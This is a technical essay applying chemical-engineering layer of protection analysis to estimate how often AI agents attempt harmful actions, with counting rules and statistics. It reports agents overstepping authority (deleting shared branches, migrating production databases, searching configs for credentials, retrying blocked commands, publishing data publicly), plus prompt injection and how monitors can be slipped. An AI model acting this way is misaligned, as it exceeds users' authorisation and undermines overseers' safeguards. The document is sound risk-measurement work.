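# Estimating initiating event frequencies for harmful AI agent actions

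## Layer of protection analysis and the place of the initiating event

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by using tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots that only answer a prompt. An agent splits an objective into steps, works through them over many rounds of decisions, and changes external records or workflows, usually without a person approving each change. Some of those changes are hard to reverse. For example, an agent can delete a company's production database, the live one its customers use, in seconds, and the company's recovery may depend on the previous night's backup.

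Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method from chemical engineering for estimating how often a particular harm will happen. The analyst starts with the initiating event frequency, which is how many times a year something sets the hazard in motion, and multiplies it by the chance that each safeguard fails. Chemical engineers can estimate the initiating event frequency from decades of equipment records, but companies that run AI agents don't have such records, so much of the difficulty in applying LOPA to agents is in estimating this frequency.

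### Where the method came from

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) grew out of arguments about how many safeguards a plant needs. A typical chemical process has several, such as a control system, alarms, relief valves and dikes, and someone can always propose one more. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), codified the method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). According to the book, companies sometimes settled these arguments by emotional appeal or by "the loudness or persistence of an individual".

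In 1993 CCPS published guidelines on plant automation that sketched a risk-based way to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown must be. Several companies developed the idea separately. They discussed their work at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997 and agreed that the method needed a book. The next year CCPS assembled a team from Dow, DuPont, Shell and other firms to write down what industry was already doing. CCPS later published two companion volumes, *Guidelines for enabling conditions and conditional modifiers in layers of protection analysis* (2013) and *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers* (2015).

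The method falls between a review team's qualitative judgement and a full quantitative risk study. An analyst takes one scenario, which pairs one cause with one consequence, estimates its frequency to the nearest power of ten, and compares the result with a frequency the company has decided to tolerate. If the estimate is too high, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one. Two of the 2001 book's principal authors now think industry uses the method too often. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) guess that engineers have performed several million of these analyses, whereas some of the originators had expected to need one for 1 to 5% of the scenarios a hazard review identifies. They also advise users to trust the comparison between design options more than the numbers themselves.

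### The formula and a worked example

In its fuller form the calculation has four kinds of factor:

harm frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling conditions × failure probabilities of the layers × conditional modifiers

The first factor is a frequency and the rest are probabilities, so the product is in events per year. Bridges and colleagues often see analysts include a second frequency by mistake, which gives an answer in events per year squared. Where several causes can lead to the same harm, the analyst calculates a frequency for each and adds them.

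Suppose a control loop (a sensor, a controller and a valve) keeps a pressurised tank of flammable liquid cool, and the loop fails 0.1 times a year. Losing the cooling is dangerous only in the hottest three months, which gives a factor of 0.25. Two safeguards can prevent the tank from bursting: an operator, who fails to respond to a temperature alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve, which fails to open one time in a hundred. If the tank bursts, the vapour ignites with probability 0.3, and somebody is close enough to be hurt with probability 0.5.

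0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00000375 per year

That is 3.75 in a million per year, or one such accident in about 267,000 years of running the tank.

The loop failure is the **initiating event**, which CCPS defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors enough to start the sequence.

The hot season is an **enabling condition**. AIChE's summary of the 2013 volume describes this as a state that is neither a failure nor a safeguard but must hold for the scenario to proceed. The factor of 0.25 is right only if someone notices a winter failure and repairs it before summer, because a loop that breaks unnoticed in February is still broken in June. The condition must also be independent of the initiating event. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe that freezes when its electric heating loses power. If power fails once a year and Houston is freezing 2% of the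 year, multiplying the two gives the wrong frequency, because freezing weather causes some of the power failures and the 2% doesn't apply to those.

The operator and the relief valve are **protection layers**, and the 0.1 and 0.01 are their **probabilities of failure on demand**. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group after the Buncefield explosion of 2005, requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer must detect the danger, work out what to do, and do it in time. An alarm with nobody to answer it is therefore only part of a layer, and an alarm wired to the same sensor whose failure started the trouble doesn't count as a layer because it isn't independent. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that multiplying the probabilities is valid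 only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. Where they don't, the analyst needs a fault tree, which maps out the shared causes.

The probabilities of ignition and of a worker being present are **conditional modifiers**, which apply once containment is lost. They are the least certain numbers in the example. The Leadership Group found operators using 0.3 for ignition and traced the figure to offshore blowouts, which are a poor guide to a vapour cloud at a fuel depot. Bridges and colleagues would set ignition to 1 whenever high pressure breaks the equipment, because the breakage itself is likely to create a spark. They would also set presence to 1 for any area that people occupy more than 30% of the time. These assumptions alone raise the tank's figure to 25 in a million, nearly seven times higher.

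They advise leaving out enabling conditions and conditional modifiers altogether, because analysts use them to "cook" down a result that is too high. The Leadership Group permits them but asks for a reasoned case for each value. Both positions seem defensible. A company that leaves the modifiers out has to define the harm earlier in the chain of events, as "tank bursts" rather than "worker dies", and set its tolerable frequency to match.

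### How plants obtain the starting number

The Leadership Group gives separate rules for equipment and for people. Equipment has a failure rate per year, ideally from the site's own records. A person's mistake has no natural rate per year, because it can happen only while the person is doing the task. So the analyst multiplies the number of times a year that someone does the task by the probability of an error each time. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) lists 0.01 as a typical error probability for a trained person who is not under stress. At that rate, a crew that fills a tank 50 times a year will make a serious filling error about once every two years. The same split matters for software agents, which resemble the filling crew more than the control loop: they do harm in the course of tasks, so the count of tasks has to enter somewhere. (Whether human error probabilities carry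 over to agents is a separate question.)

Site records are the preferred source, but they are easy to misread. Bridges and colleagues describe plants that claim their equipment is better than average based on 20 years of operation, which may be too short a time to show anything about a rare failure. Staff at such plants may also leave out faults that someone found and fixed before they caused trouble. For ordinary control systems, the standard BS EN 61511 does not let a plant claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.09 a year, even if its own records look better. The tank example uses this limit, rounded to 0.1 a year.

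When a site has no usable records, it turns to generic tables, whose entries are mostly powers of ten. Committees of company engineers build these tables by pooling and debating their firms' measurements. An example table in the 2001 book gave a relief valve a failure probability of 0.001, but the committee for the 2015 volume concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. Several companies then shared studies of the shut-off valves on either side of a relief valve, which disable it when closed. Their staff had found these valves wrongly closed 1 to 4% of the time, even though the tag meant to guarantee that they were open was still attached. The committee settled on 0.1 for any relief valve with these shut-off valves, unless a site proves by independent audit that it does better. CCPS also keeps a database of values that employees of its member companies can consult.

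Bridges and colleagues put the usual uncertainty in even a good table entry at a factor of ten in either direction. They doubt that errors in different factors cancel, since the same management is responsible for all the equipment. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, where licensing studies estimated the chance of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year. Bridges and colleagues count between five and eight meltdowns at the world's commercial reactors in about 9,000 reactor-years, or close to one in a thousand per reactor-year.

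### The same scheme for an agent that deletes a database

The four kinds of factor carry over without much strain.

| Term | Cooled tank | Agent and database |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | The cooling loop fails | The agent issues a command to delete the production database |
| Enabling condition | It is the hot season | The agent's session has credentials that reach production |
| Protection layer | An operator answers the alarm; the relief valve opens | A filter blocks the command; a person refuses to approve it |
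| Conditional modifier | The vapour ignites; a worker is nearby | No usable backup exists |

The plant guidance has rules that fit some unclear cases. An operator who double-checks their own work gets no credit for a separate layer, because the Leadership Group treats self-checking as part of the operator's reliability. By the same logic, an agent that considers a deletion and decides against it has not made an attempt, and such decisions lower the initiating event frequency. Written procedures don't count as layers either, because they can't detect a hazard or act on one. The same would apply to an instruction telling the agent never to touch production. The instruction may well make attempts rarer, but it can't stop a command the agent has already issued.

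Other items could go in more than one row. An analyst might record the lack of production credentials as an enabling condition or as an access control that serves as a protection layer, and might treat backups as a modifier or as a late safeguard. Either choice works as long as the analyst credits each item only once.

### Counting before any safeguard acts

Taking the initiating event frequency from incident reports is a tempting mistake, because it counts existing safeguards twice. Suppose a company's agents issue 20 commands a year that would delete production data, and an approval step stops nine in ten. Two deletions a year go through. An analyst who takes two as the initiating event frequency and multiplies it by the approval step's failure probability of 0.1 will predict one deletion every five years. The true rate is still two a year, since the reported incidents are the ones left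 after the approval step.

For this reason the Leadership Group tells analysts to leave out every alarm, trip and interlock while they list the ways a hazard can begin. It adds that people who aren't thinking about safeguards may come up with causes that no safeguard covers. Analysts can still use a rate of completed harms to check the finished calculation. They can also use it as the starting point for judging a new safeguard the company adds later, provided the old ones stay as they were.

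Industrial plants are poor at counting events that a safeguard stopped. Bridges and colleagues think a healthy site should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but they estimate that the industry actually reports about two. Counting these events should be easier for AI agents, because a computer can record every command an agent issues, including those a filter refused.

Karim and colleagues build the same separation into a formula for agents. They multiply the frequency of a threat by factors for how reachable, exploitable, severe and prone to spreading it is, then divide by a term for the effectiveness of the controls. Controls appear only in the divisor, so none is counted twice. They model an adversary who is trying to cause harm, not an agent that goes wrong during ordinary work. Their scores use default parameter values and are meant only for comparing scenarios. The threat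 frequency is an input to the formula and still has to be measured.

### Rare and frequent demands

Each time an initiating event occurs, it places a demand on the first layer. In most plant scenarios demands are rare, fewer than about one a year, and LOPA's multiplication is designed for that case. Agents may place demands more often. A company that runs 5,000 agent sessions a day, with one attempted deletion in every 100,000 sessions, would see about 18 attempts a year.

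*Cyber LOPA* (2020) sets out the method's probability model, in which the number of initiating events in each period is random and all the layers either fail at once or do not. The average number of harms is the event rate times the probability that all the layers fail. In a plant, though, a failure probability usually reflects a hidden fault. A relief valve, for example, sticks and stays stuck until the next test reveals it. If the valve sticks at a rate of λ per year and the plant tests it every T years, it is out of action for a fraction λT/2 of the time on average, and that fraction is its probability of failure on demand.

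Bridges and colleagues treat demands as frequent when they occur more than twice as often as the plant tests the layer. Their example has 10 demands a year on a layer with a failure probability of 0.01 and a yearly test. Plain multiplication gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 harms a year. But a failure probability of 0.01 with a yearly test implies only 0.02 faults a year. Each fault would last half a year on average and meet about five demands in that time, so the multiplication counts five accidents per fault. In reality, the first accident exposes the fault and someone repairs it. The harm rate is about 0.02 a year, which is the failure rate of the layer itself and doesn't depend on the initiating frequency. The failure probabilities of any further layers then multiply that 0.02 in the usual way.

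Whether the correction applies to agents depends on how their safeguards fail. Some safeguards stay failed until someone fixes them. If an engineer switches off a permission check and forgets to restore it, the next attempt gets through, and the rate of harm is roughly the rate at which people leave the check off. The correction is valid only if someone notices the first harm, which is likely for a deleted database but much less likely for a quiet data leak. Other safeguards can work on one attempt and fail on the next. A monitor (a model that screens proposed commands) might miss one harmful command in a hundred, and a tired reviewer might approve one in a hundred without reading it. If those misses are independent, plain multiplication is correct at any frequency.

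The gap between the two cases widens as attempts increase. At 1,000 attempts a year, a monitor that misses one in a hundred lets through 10 harms a year, while the layer with the hidden fault still lets through about 0.02. Halving the attempts would halve the harms the monitor lets through but leave the other layer's figure almost unchanged.

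## What counts as an attempt, and per what

An agent that makes 1,000 attempts a year could be reckless or careful, depending on what its owner counts as an attempt and how much work the agent did that year. Two studies of coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, show how much the definition matters. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) found misbehaviour in 29% of about 43,000 recorded runs at Meta. That includes getting stuck in loops and calling tools with bad arguments, which waste time but rarely destroy anything. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent had done. Only 11 of those episodes left damage that was hard to reverse. An analyst could calculate a failure rate from all 16,118 episodes or from just the 11,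 and the two rates would differ by a factor of nearly 1,500 even though they came from the same logs.

The amount of work matters just as much. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. American manufacturers must report crashes to a federal regulator, but a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so no one can rank the companies from the reports alone. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because they also knew the cars had driven 7.14 million miles. Even then, the comparison holds only if the two groups drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

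*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three reasons why a count of AI incidents might rise: people report more of them, people use AI more, or each use does more harm. An initiating event frequency should reflect changes in use and in harm per use, but not changes in reporting. The analyst needs to know use and harm per use separately.

### The action, the authorisation and the severity

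For LOPA, an attempt is a command or tool call that would cause a defined harm if nothing stopped it. To find attempts in a run log (the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results), an analyst has to judge what each command would do, whether the user authorised it, and how bad the result could be.

An action counts as harmful if it is destructive, costly or irreversible. These categories overlap, but an action can belong to only one. Leaking a password is irreversible but destroys nothing, and forgetting to shut down a cluster of rented processors wastes money but does no other damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a ready-made list of harmful actions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a second model, the classifier, replaces the user's approval and blocks dangerous commands. It follows more than twenty default rules on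 what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside the organization, and running production deployments.

Some of the rules cover actions that do no direct harm, such as switching off logging. An analyst should count these separately, because LOPA assumes that protection layers fail independently of the initiating event. That assumption is false when an agent disables a monitor and then deletes a database.

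Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition of an unauthorised action. Slightly simplified, it is:

op is overeager if op ∉ A, and op either changes Σ or reads from R

Here op is a single operation, A is the set of actions that the user's request authorises (explicitly or by implication), Σ is the state of the computer, and R is a list of sensitive places such as stored passwords. The formula was written for tests with the permission checks switched off, where every command takes effect. In a deployed system a blocked command changes nothing, so the formula would miss it. For LOPA, the formula needs to use the change that the command would have made. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) comes closer to what LOPA needs. It counts a write to an off-limits app even if the app refuses it, and it counts an agent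 as having followed a planted instruction even if the agent later undoes the result.

Authorisation is harder to judge. Anthropic's classifier applies a strict rule that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and asking "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. Someone applying a more lenient rule to the same logs would count fewer attempts.

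The rate also depends on how precisely users state what the agent may do. Qu and colleagues prepared 76 tasks in two versions, identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 went out of bounds in 17.1% of tasks without the paragraph and in none with it.

Sometimes the user asked for the deletion. The result may be just as disastrous, but the initiating event is then the user's mistake and its frequency depends on the user, so it belongs in a separate LOPA scenario.

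For severity, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers a usable scheme. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using two scales from 0 to 10. The first measures the severity of the harm, with three anchor points:

| Score | Meaning | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible, confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
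| 7 | Production-level harm | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, and the article gives no anchor points for it. Keeping the scores separate lets an analyst choose the cut-offs later, for example severity of at least 7 with little sign of a request, and recount without regrading everything.

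The precision of such scores is doubtful. When two experts in Tang and colleagues' study graded 100 episodes for severity, they agreed on 71%. The model that graded the full set matched the experts' reconciled severity grade 64% of the time, but it matched them 96% of the time on the simpler question of whether anyone had fixed the problem. The study's scale had only a handful of levels, and a scale with eleven leaves more room to disagree. Since LOPA works in powers of ten, a few broad severity bands are probably enough.

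The score should describe what the command could have done if no backup existed, because the LOPA calculation allows for backups separately.

### Four causes with separate rates

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and keeps an internal log of incidents.

An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Another attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. A third hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

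An honest mistake is a misjudgement of what a command will affect. The agent might think that a shared resource exists only for testing, or that someone else's branch is its own. In one case from the log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been a colleague's. This looks like a mistake, but mistakes are hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic, for example, attributes the deletion of remote branches to overeagerness but also describes it as a misinterpreted instruction.

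The third cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or tool result and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it had not seen this last cause in practice.

A single combined rate would hide that these causes respond to different conditions. Overeager actions become more common when requests are vague or something blocks the obvious route. Their rate also depends on the framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask before continuing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also found that the same models behaved very differently in different frameworks. Honest mistakes should depend more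 on how clearly a company labels its systems, since clear names make an agent less likely to confuse test with production.

The injection rate depends on what attackers do. An agent that reads only its company's own files may go for years without encountering a planted instruction, then encounter hundreds in a week once someone targets it. Past frequency is a weak guide to future frequency because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Misalignment would be a property of the model, so every copy could share it. A company running 1,000 copies might then see many attempts at once instead of attempts spread out over time.

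The safeguards also differ by cause. Auto mode includes a probe that scans web pages and tool results for planted instructions, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. An analyst therefore needs a separate LOPA calculation for each cause, and can add the resulting harm frequencies at the end.

Analysts won't always be able to assign a cause to each attempt. Tang and colleagues used a different list of causes, and in 27% of episodes the log didn't show which one applied. Analysts should count such attempts in an "unknown" row, because dropping them would lower the total.

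*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three types, which helps to predict when a rate will change. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent meets. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. An incident usually involves several of these. In a prompt injection, for example, the malicious page is a contextual factor and the missing input filter is a system factor.

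Analysts can identify the context from user prompts and retrieved pages, and cognitive errors from the agent's written reasoning and actions. A new model version changes the system factors, and moving an agent from writing tests to running deployments changes the context. Either change calls for a new count, because the old attempt rate may no longer apply.

### Finding events that no log has shown

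Incident logs contain only what has already happened, whereas system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, starts from the design. The analyst lists the commands each controller can issue and asks how each could be unsafe. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". They list such actions even where a safeguard exists, which fits LOPA's rule of counting events before any safeguard acts.

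There are four types. The examples here are for an imaginary agent that maintains a database.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The agent starts a migration without making a backup |
| An action is harmful in its context | The agent deletes a production table while repairing a test |
| An action comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old table before it has finished copying the data |
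| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent leaves an expensive load test running all weekend |

A search for deletion commands would find the second and third of these and probably miss the others. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of STPA to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing events and sending email. In one scenario it identifies, the agent moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment and names the appointment in its email to colleagues. Each tool works properly, and the harm comes from passing private information from one to another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The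 calendar analysis also found an omission, in which the agent moves a meeting and doesn't tell the people attending.

A definition based on commands doesn't fit omissions well. If the agent migrates a database without a backup, the analyst can count the migration command, which the missing backup made dangerous. If the agent fails to notify someone, there is no command to count, so the analyst has to count the occasions when a notification was due but wasn't sent. Where several individually harmless calls combine to cause harm, it is natural to count the call that completes the harm, such as sending an email.

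STPA produces no frequencies, and Leveson doubts that anyone should assign them to software. In her introduction to the handbook, she argues that methods based on chains of events, which would include LOPA, work only if failures are random, and that software and human failures aren't. She also describes a battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

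This objection has less force when the task is only to count attempts. Agents vary from one run to the next, but their rates can be fairly stable over a large, fixed set of tasks. Qu and colleagues generated their main test set from three random seeds and got overeager rates of 12.8%, 11.4% and 12.4% for one pairing of model and framework. On the smaller set of 76 tasks, however, another pairing had a rate of 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another. Even when the rate for known events is stable, an analyst can't use it to learn about an interaction that nobody has thought of. The two methods work best together, because the analyst can use STPA to list the events and the logs to count each one, including those with a count of zero.

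### Choosing the unit of exposure

Exposure is the amount of agent activity over which the analyst counts attempts. Each possible unit distorts the rate in its own way.

| Unit | Main distortion |
|---|---|
| Tool call | An agent that makes many harmless calls looks safer |
| Turn (one user message and the work that follows) | An agent that does more work per message looks worse |
| Session | Long and short sessions count the same |
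| Hour | A faster agent looks worse, and so does one that runs several subagents at once |
| Opportunity | The result depends on what the analyst regards as tempting |

Tool calls are easy to count, but their number varies with the framework. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that one framework, Agno, often ran files again after intermediate edits. Those repeats add calls without adding work, so they lower the rate per call.

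Tang and colleagues' data show how much a comparison between agents can depend on whether episodes are counted per turn or per session. They compared agents inside a code editor with agents that developers run from a command line. The editor agents had 0.132 episodes per turn and the command-line agents 0.051, a ratio of 2.6. Command-line sessions have more turns, so the gap per session is smaller. The study's published percentages work out to about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of only 1.25.

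Sessions are convenient because companies already count them, but they aren't independent. In the same study, a session with a misalignment episode was followed by another such session 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. The unit can also hide repeated events. Qu and colleagues mark a run as overeager whether the agent oversteps once or five times. The rates for Nanda and colleagues' four categories of misbehaviour add up to 42%, although only 29% of runs included any misbehaviour, because some runs fall into more than one category. Incident collections raise a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, counts registry records, not victims.

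A rate per opportunity is the most informative about the agent itself. An opportunity is a situation in which a harmful action is available and tempting, such as a failed deployment check with an option to skip it. Lia and Dipta record whether the text they planted actually reached the agent, which makes it possible to calculate this rate. If an agent follows a planted instruction in 5% of all runs but reads it in only half of them, its rate per opportunity is 10%.

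That figure is easier to carry from one company to another, because the analyst can combine it with local numbers:

attempts per year = sessions per year × opportunities per session × attempts per opportunity

Plant engineers measure human error as the number of errors per opportunity for error. This is harder to do for agents because the opportunities an agent did not act on leave little trace in a log. Agents also create some of their own opportunities, for instance by searching for credentials. For routine use, the session is probably the best unit, with a separate rate for each class of task and a record of tool calls and turns so that others can convert the figures to other units.

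### Counting rules and a worked log

An attempt counts even if it is blocked. Plans that the agent never acts on don't count, and Qu and colleagues likewise exclude unrealised intent. Asking the user first doesn't count either, since a careful agent should do that. But if the agent issues the command and the framework then stops it to ask for permission, that counts because the agent has already made the attempt.

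Several tries at the same harm should count as one attempt, with the number of tries recorded. In auto mode, the agent learns why the classifier blocked a command and can try another way, until three blocks in a row or twenty in a session bring in a person. The number of tries belongs in the monitor's failure probability because more tries can raise the chance that one gets through. If a monitor misses one harmful command in ten and its misses are independent, three tries give the agent a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of getting through. If the monitor always gives the same result for the same action, the chance stays at 10%.

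A retry that would cause a different harm counts as a new attempt. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site. Even repeating a legitimate command can be an attempt. In one of Lia and Dipta's tests, a command such as a payment returns an error that doesn't show whether it went through, and an agent that sends it again without checking may pay twice.

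A chain of commands counts once for each distinct harm. Deleting 40 branches in a loop is one attempt with a higher severity, but a chain that deletes a table and leaks a password is two attempts, because LOPA treats the two consequences as separate scenarios. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the attempt occurs when the script runs.

When a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) issues a harmful command, the analyst should count it once and assign it to the main agent's session. The analyst should use the human's original request to decide whether the command was authorised. Anthropic points out that the main agent's instruction looks like a user's request from inside the subagent, so relying on that instruction would make every task seem approved.

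In the invented log below, a user has asked an agent to clean up old branches and fix a deployment to staging, a test copy of the live system.

| Step | What happens | Attempts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the branches on a shared server | 0 | It only reads |
| 2 | It reasons that it could delete any branch older than a month | 0 | It issues no command |
| 3 | It issues a command to delete 14 shared branches, and a filter blocks it | 1 | Blocked attempts count |
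| 4 | It runs a script containing the same deletion, and the filter blocks it again | 0 | This is a retry |
| 5 | It asks a subagent to repair the deployment | 0 | The instruction is harmless |
| 6 | The subagent issues a chained command that posts an error log containing a password on a public site, then starts a migration on the production database; the post succeeds and the database refuses the migration | 2 | The chain has two distinct harms |
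| 7 | The agent asks whether to delete the staging database, and the user says no | 0 | It asks before acting |
| 8 | The agent overwrites its own scratch file | 0 | The severity is zero |

The total is three attempts. A list of completed harms would include only the leaked password, and the filter's records would show two blocks, both from the same attempt. The number of harmful commands is also three, but only because the retry is included and the chain is counted as a single event. The migration counts even though the subagent's login lacked permission, provided the analyst credits that restriction once, later in the calculation.

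If the session lasted half an hour and contained 40 tool calls and two user turns, the same three attempts give rates of 0.075 per tool call, 1.5 per user turn, three per session or six per hour. The agent had four opportunities to cause harm (the branches, the error log, the production database and the staging database) and made an attempt in three of them, so its rate per opportunity is 0.75.

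## Turning counts into a yearly rate

To get a yearly frequency, an analyst multiplies the attempt rate per session by the number of sessions in a year. Analysts usually estimate that rate from a handful of attempts, and a small share of the work may account for most of those attempts.

A hypothetical firm's agents run 50,000 sessions a year in three classes of work. The staff can't read every log, so they draw a random sample from each class, run a monitor on it and read whatever the monitor flags. They confirm ten attempts at harmful actions.

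| Class of work | Sessions a year | Sessions reviewed | Attempts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| Infrastructure jobs | 7,500 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Database and deployment jobs | 2,500 | 1,000 | 6 |

### From ten attempts to 28 a year

The simplest estimate for the last class is six attempts per 1,000 sessions, or 15 a year. But the six is partly luck. If every session carries the same small chance of an attempt, and one session doesn't affect another, the count follows a Poisson distribution:

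P(K = k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

Here K is the number of attempts in the sample, λ is the true rate per session and n is the number of sessions. If the true rate is six per 1,000 sessions, a sample of 1,000 sessions would contain exactly six attempts only 16% of the time, three or fewer 15% of the time, and ten or more 8% of the time.

The analyst has to infer the rate from the count. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a spread of plausible rates, called the prior, and updating it with the data. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a convenient family of priors, the gamma distributions. A gamma prior has two parameters, a and b, and works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a attempts in b sessions. After K attempts in n more sessions, the mean estimated rate is (a + K)/(b + n).

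An analyst with no earlier evidence can use the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that sets a to one half and b to zero:

rate per session = (K + 0.5)/n

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate rates from a few rare events. Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003), in *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, cover the statistics for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For the invented firm, the Jeffreys estimates are:

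| Class of work | Rate per session | Attempts a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 1.5/20,000 = 0.000075 | 3.0 | 0.2 to 9 |
| Infrastructure jobs | 3.5/3,000 = 0.00117 | 8.75 | 2 to 20 |
| Database and deployment jobs | 6.5/1,000 = 0.0065 | 16.25 | 6 to 31 |
| All work | | 28 | 14 to 46 |

The interval for the total is proportionally narrower than any of the three above it, because the class estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all too low. Its upper end is only about three times its lower end, which is precise by the standards of LOPA, where even a good table entry may be off by a factor of ten. However, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for attempts that the monitor misses or reviewers misjudge.

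Adding a half to the count matters only when the count is very small. Littlewood and Strigini's "ignorance" prior is equivalent to adding one instead. For routine edits, adding nothing would give two attempts a year and adding one would give four. For database jobs, the figures would be 15 and 17.5 attempts a year.

The formula can still inflate the total if the analyst divides the data too finely. Suppose the firm splits each class by the four causes of attempts (overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment) and applies the formula to all 12 cells. Every cell gains half an attempt, including the empty ones, and the total rises from 28 to 38.5 with no new evidence. It is better to estimate each class first and then divide the result among the causes in proportion to what reviewers found.

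The table also shows where more reviewing would help. The total has a standard deviation of about 8.3 attempts a year, and most of it comes from database jobs. Reviewing another 1,000 database jobs would cut the standard deviation to about 6.9, if attempts turn up at the same rate, while reviewing another 1,000 routine edits would barely change it.

### Weighting by the task mix

Database and deployment jobs are 5% of the firm's sessions and produce 58% of its estimated attempts. The yearly total therefore depends heavily on how many of them there are. If the firm doubles these jobs to 5,000 and cuts routine edits to 37,500, it still runs 50,000 sessions, but the estimate changes to:

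37,500 × 0.000075 + 7,500 × 0.00117 + 5,000 × 0.0065 ≈ 44 a year

Attempts rise by more than half even though the agent behaves as before. Someone looking only at the total might conclude that the latest model was more prone to harmful actions than the last one.

Software engineers have used this kind of weighting for decades. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes an operational profile, which lists every function of a system with its probability of occurring in use. The probabilities add up to one. Musa (1999) gives part of a profile for a telephone service, in which 18% of operations are voice calls that are answered and don't involve a pager, and 15% are fax calls. Engineers can test each function in proportion to its use, so that the failure rate in testing resembles the rate in service.

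The invented firm reviewed 40% of its database jobs and 50% of its routine edits, and corrected for the difference by estimating each class separately. Before adding any halves, this gives 24.5 attempts a year. Scaling up the ten attempts in 24,000 sessions without separating the classes would give 21. The gap would have been much larger if the firm had reviewed a far smaller share of its database jobs than of its routine edits.

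Weighting works only if sessions within a class are alike. A database job on a test server and one on a production server may carry very different risks, and a shift from one to the other would not show up in the firm's three classes. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system also differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to convert results from one site to another. A firm that borrows another company's per-class rates faces the same problem.

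### Allowing for the monitor's mistakes

The firm's staff read only the sessions that the monitor flagged, so their ten attempts leave out any that it missed. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity is 0.8, meaning that it flags 80% of real attempts. In the Poisson model, this has the same effect as reviewing only 80% of the sample with a perfect monitor. The estimate for each class becomes (K + 0.5)/(0.8n), and the total becomes:

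28/0.8 = 35 attempts a year

This is the firm's initiating event frequency. The frequency of actual harm will be lower because it also depends on safeguards and backups. The interval widens to about 18 to 58, even assuming the sensitivity is known. A sensitivity of 0.6 would give an estimate of 47 a year, and 0.9 would give 31. Sensitivity may also vary with the work. If the monitor catches 60% of attempts in database jobs and 90% elsewhere, the estimate would be about 40 a year.

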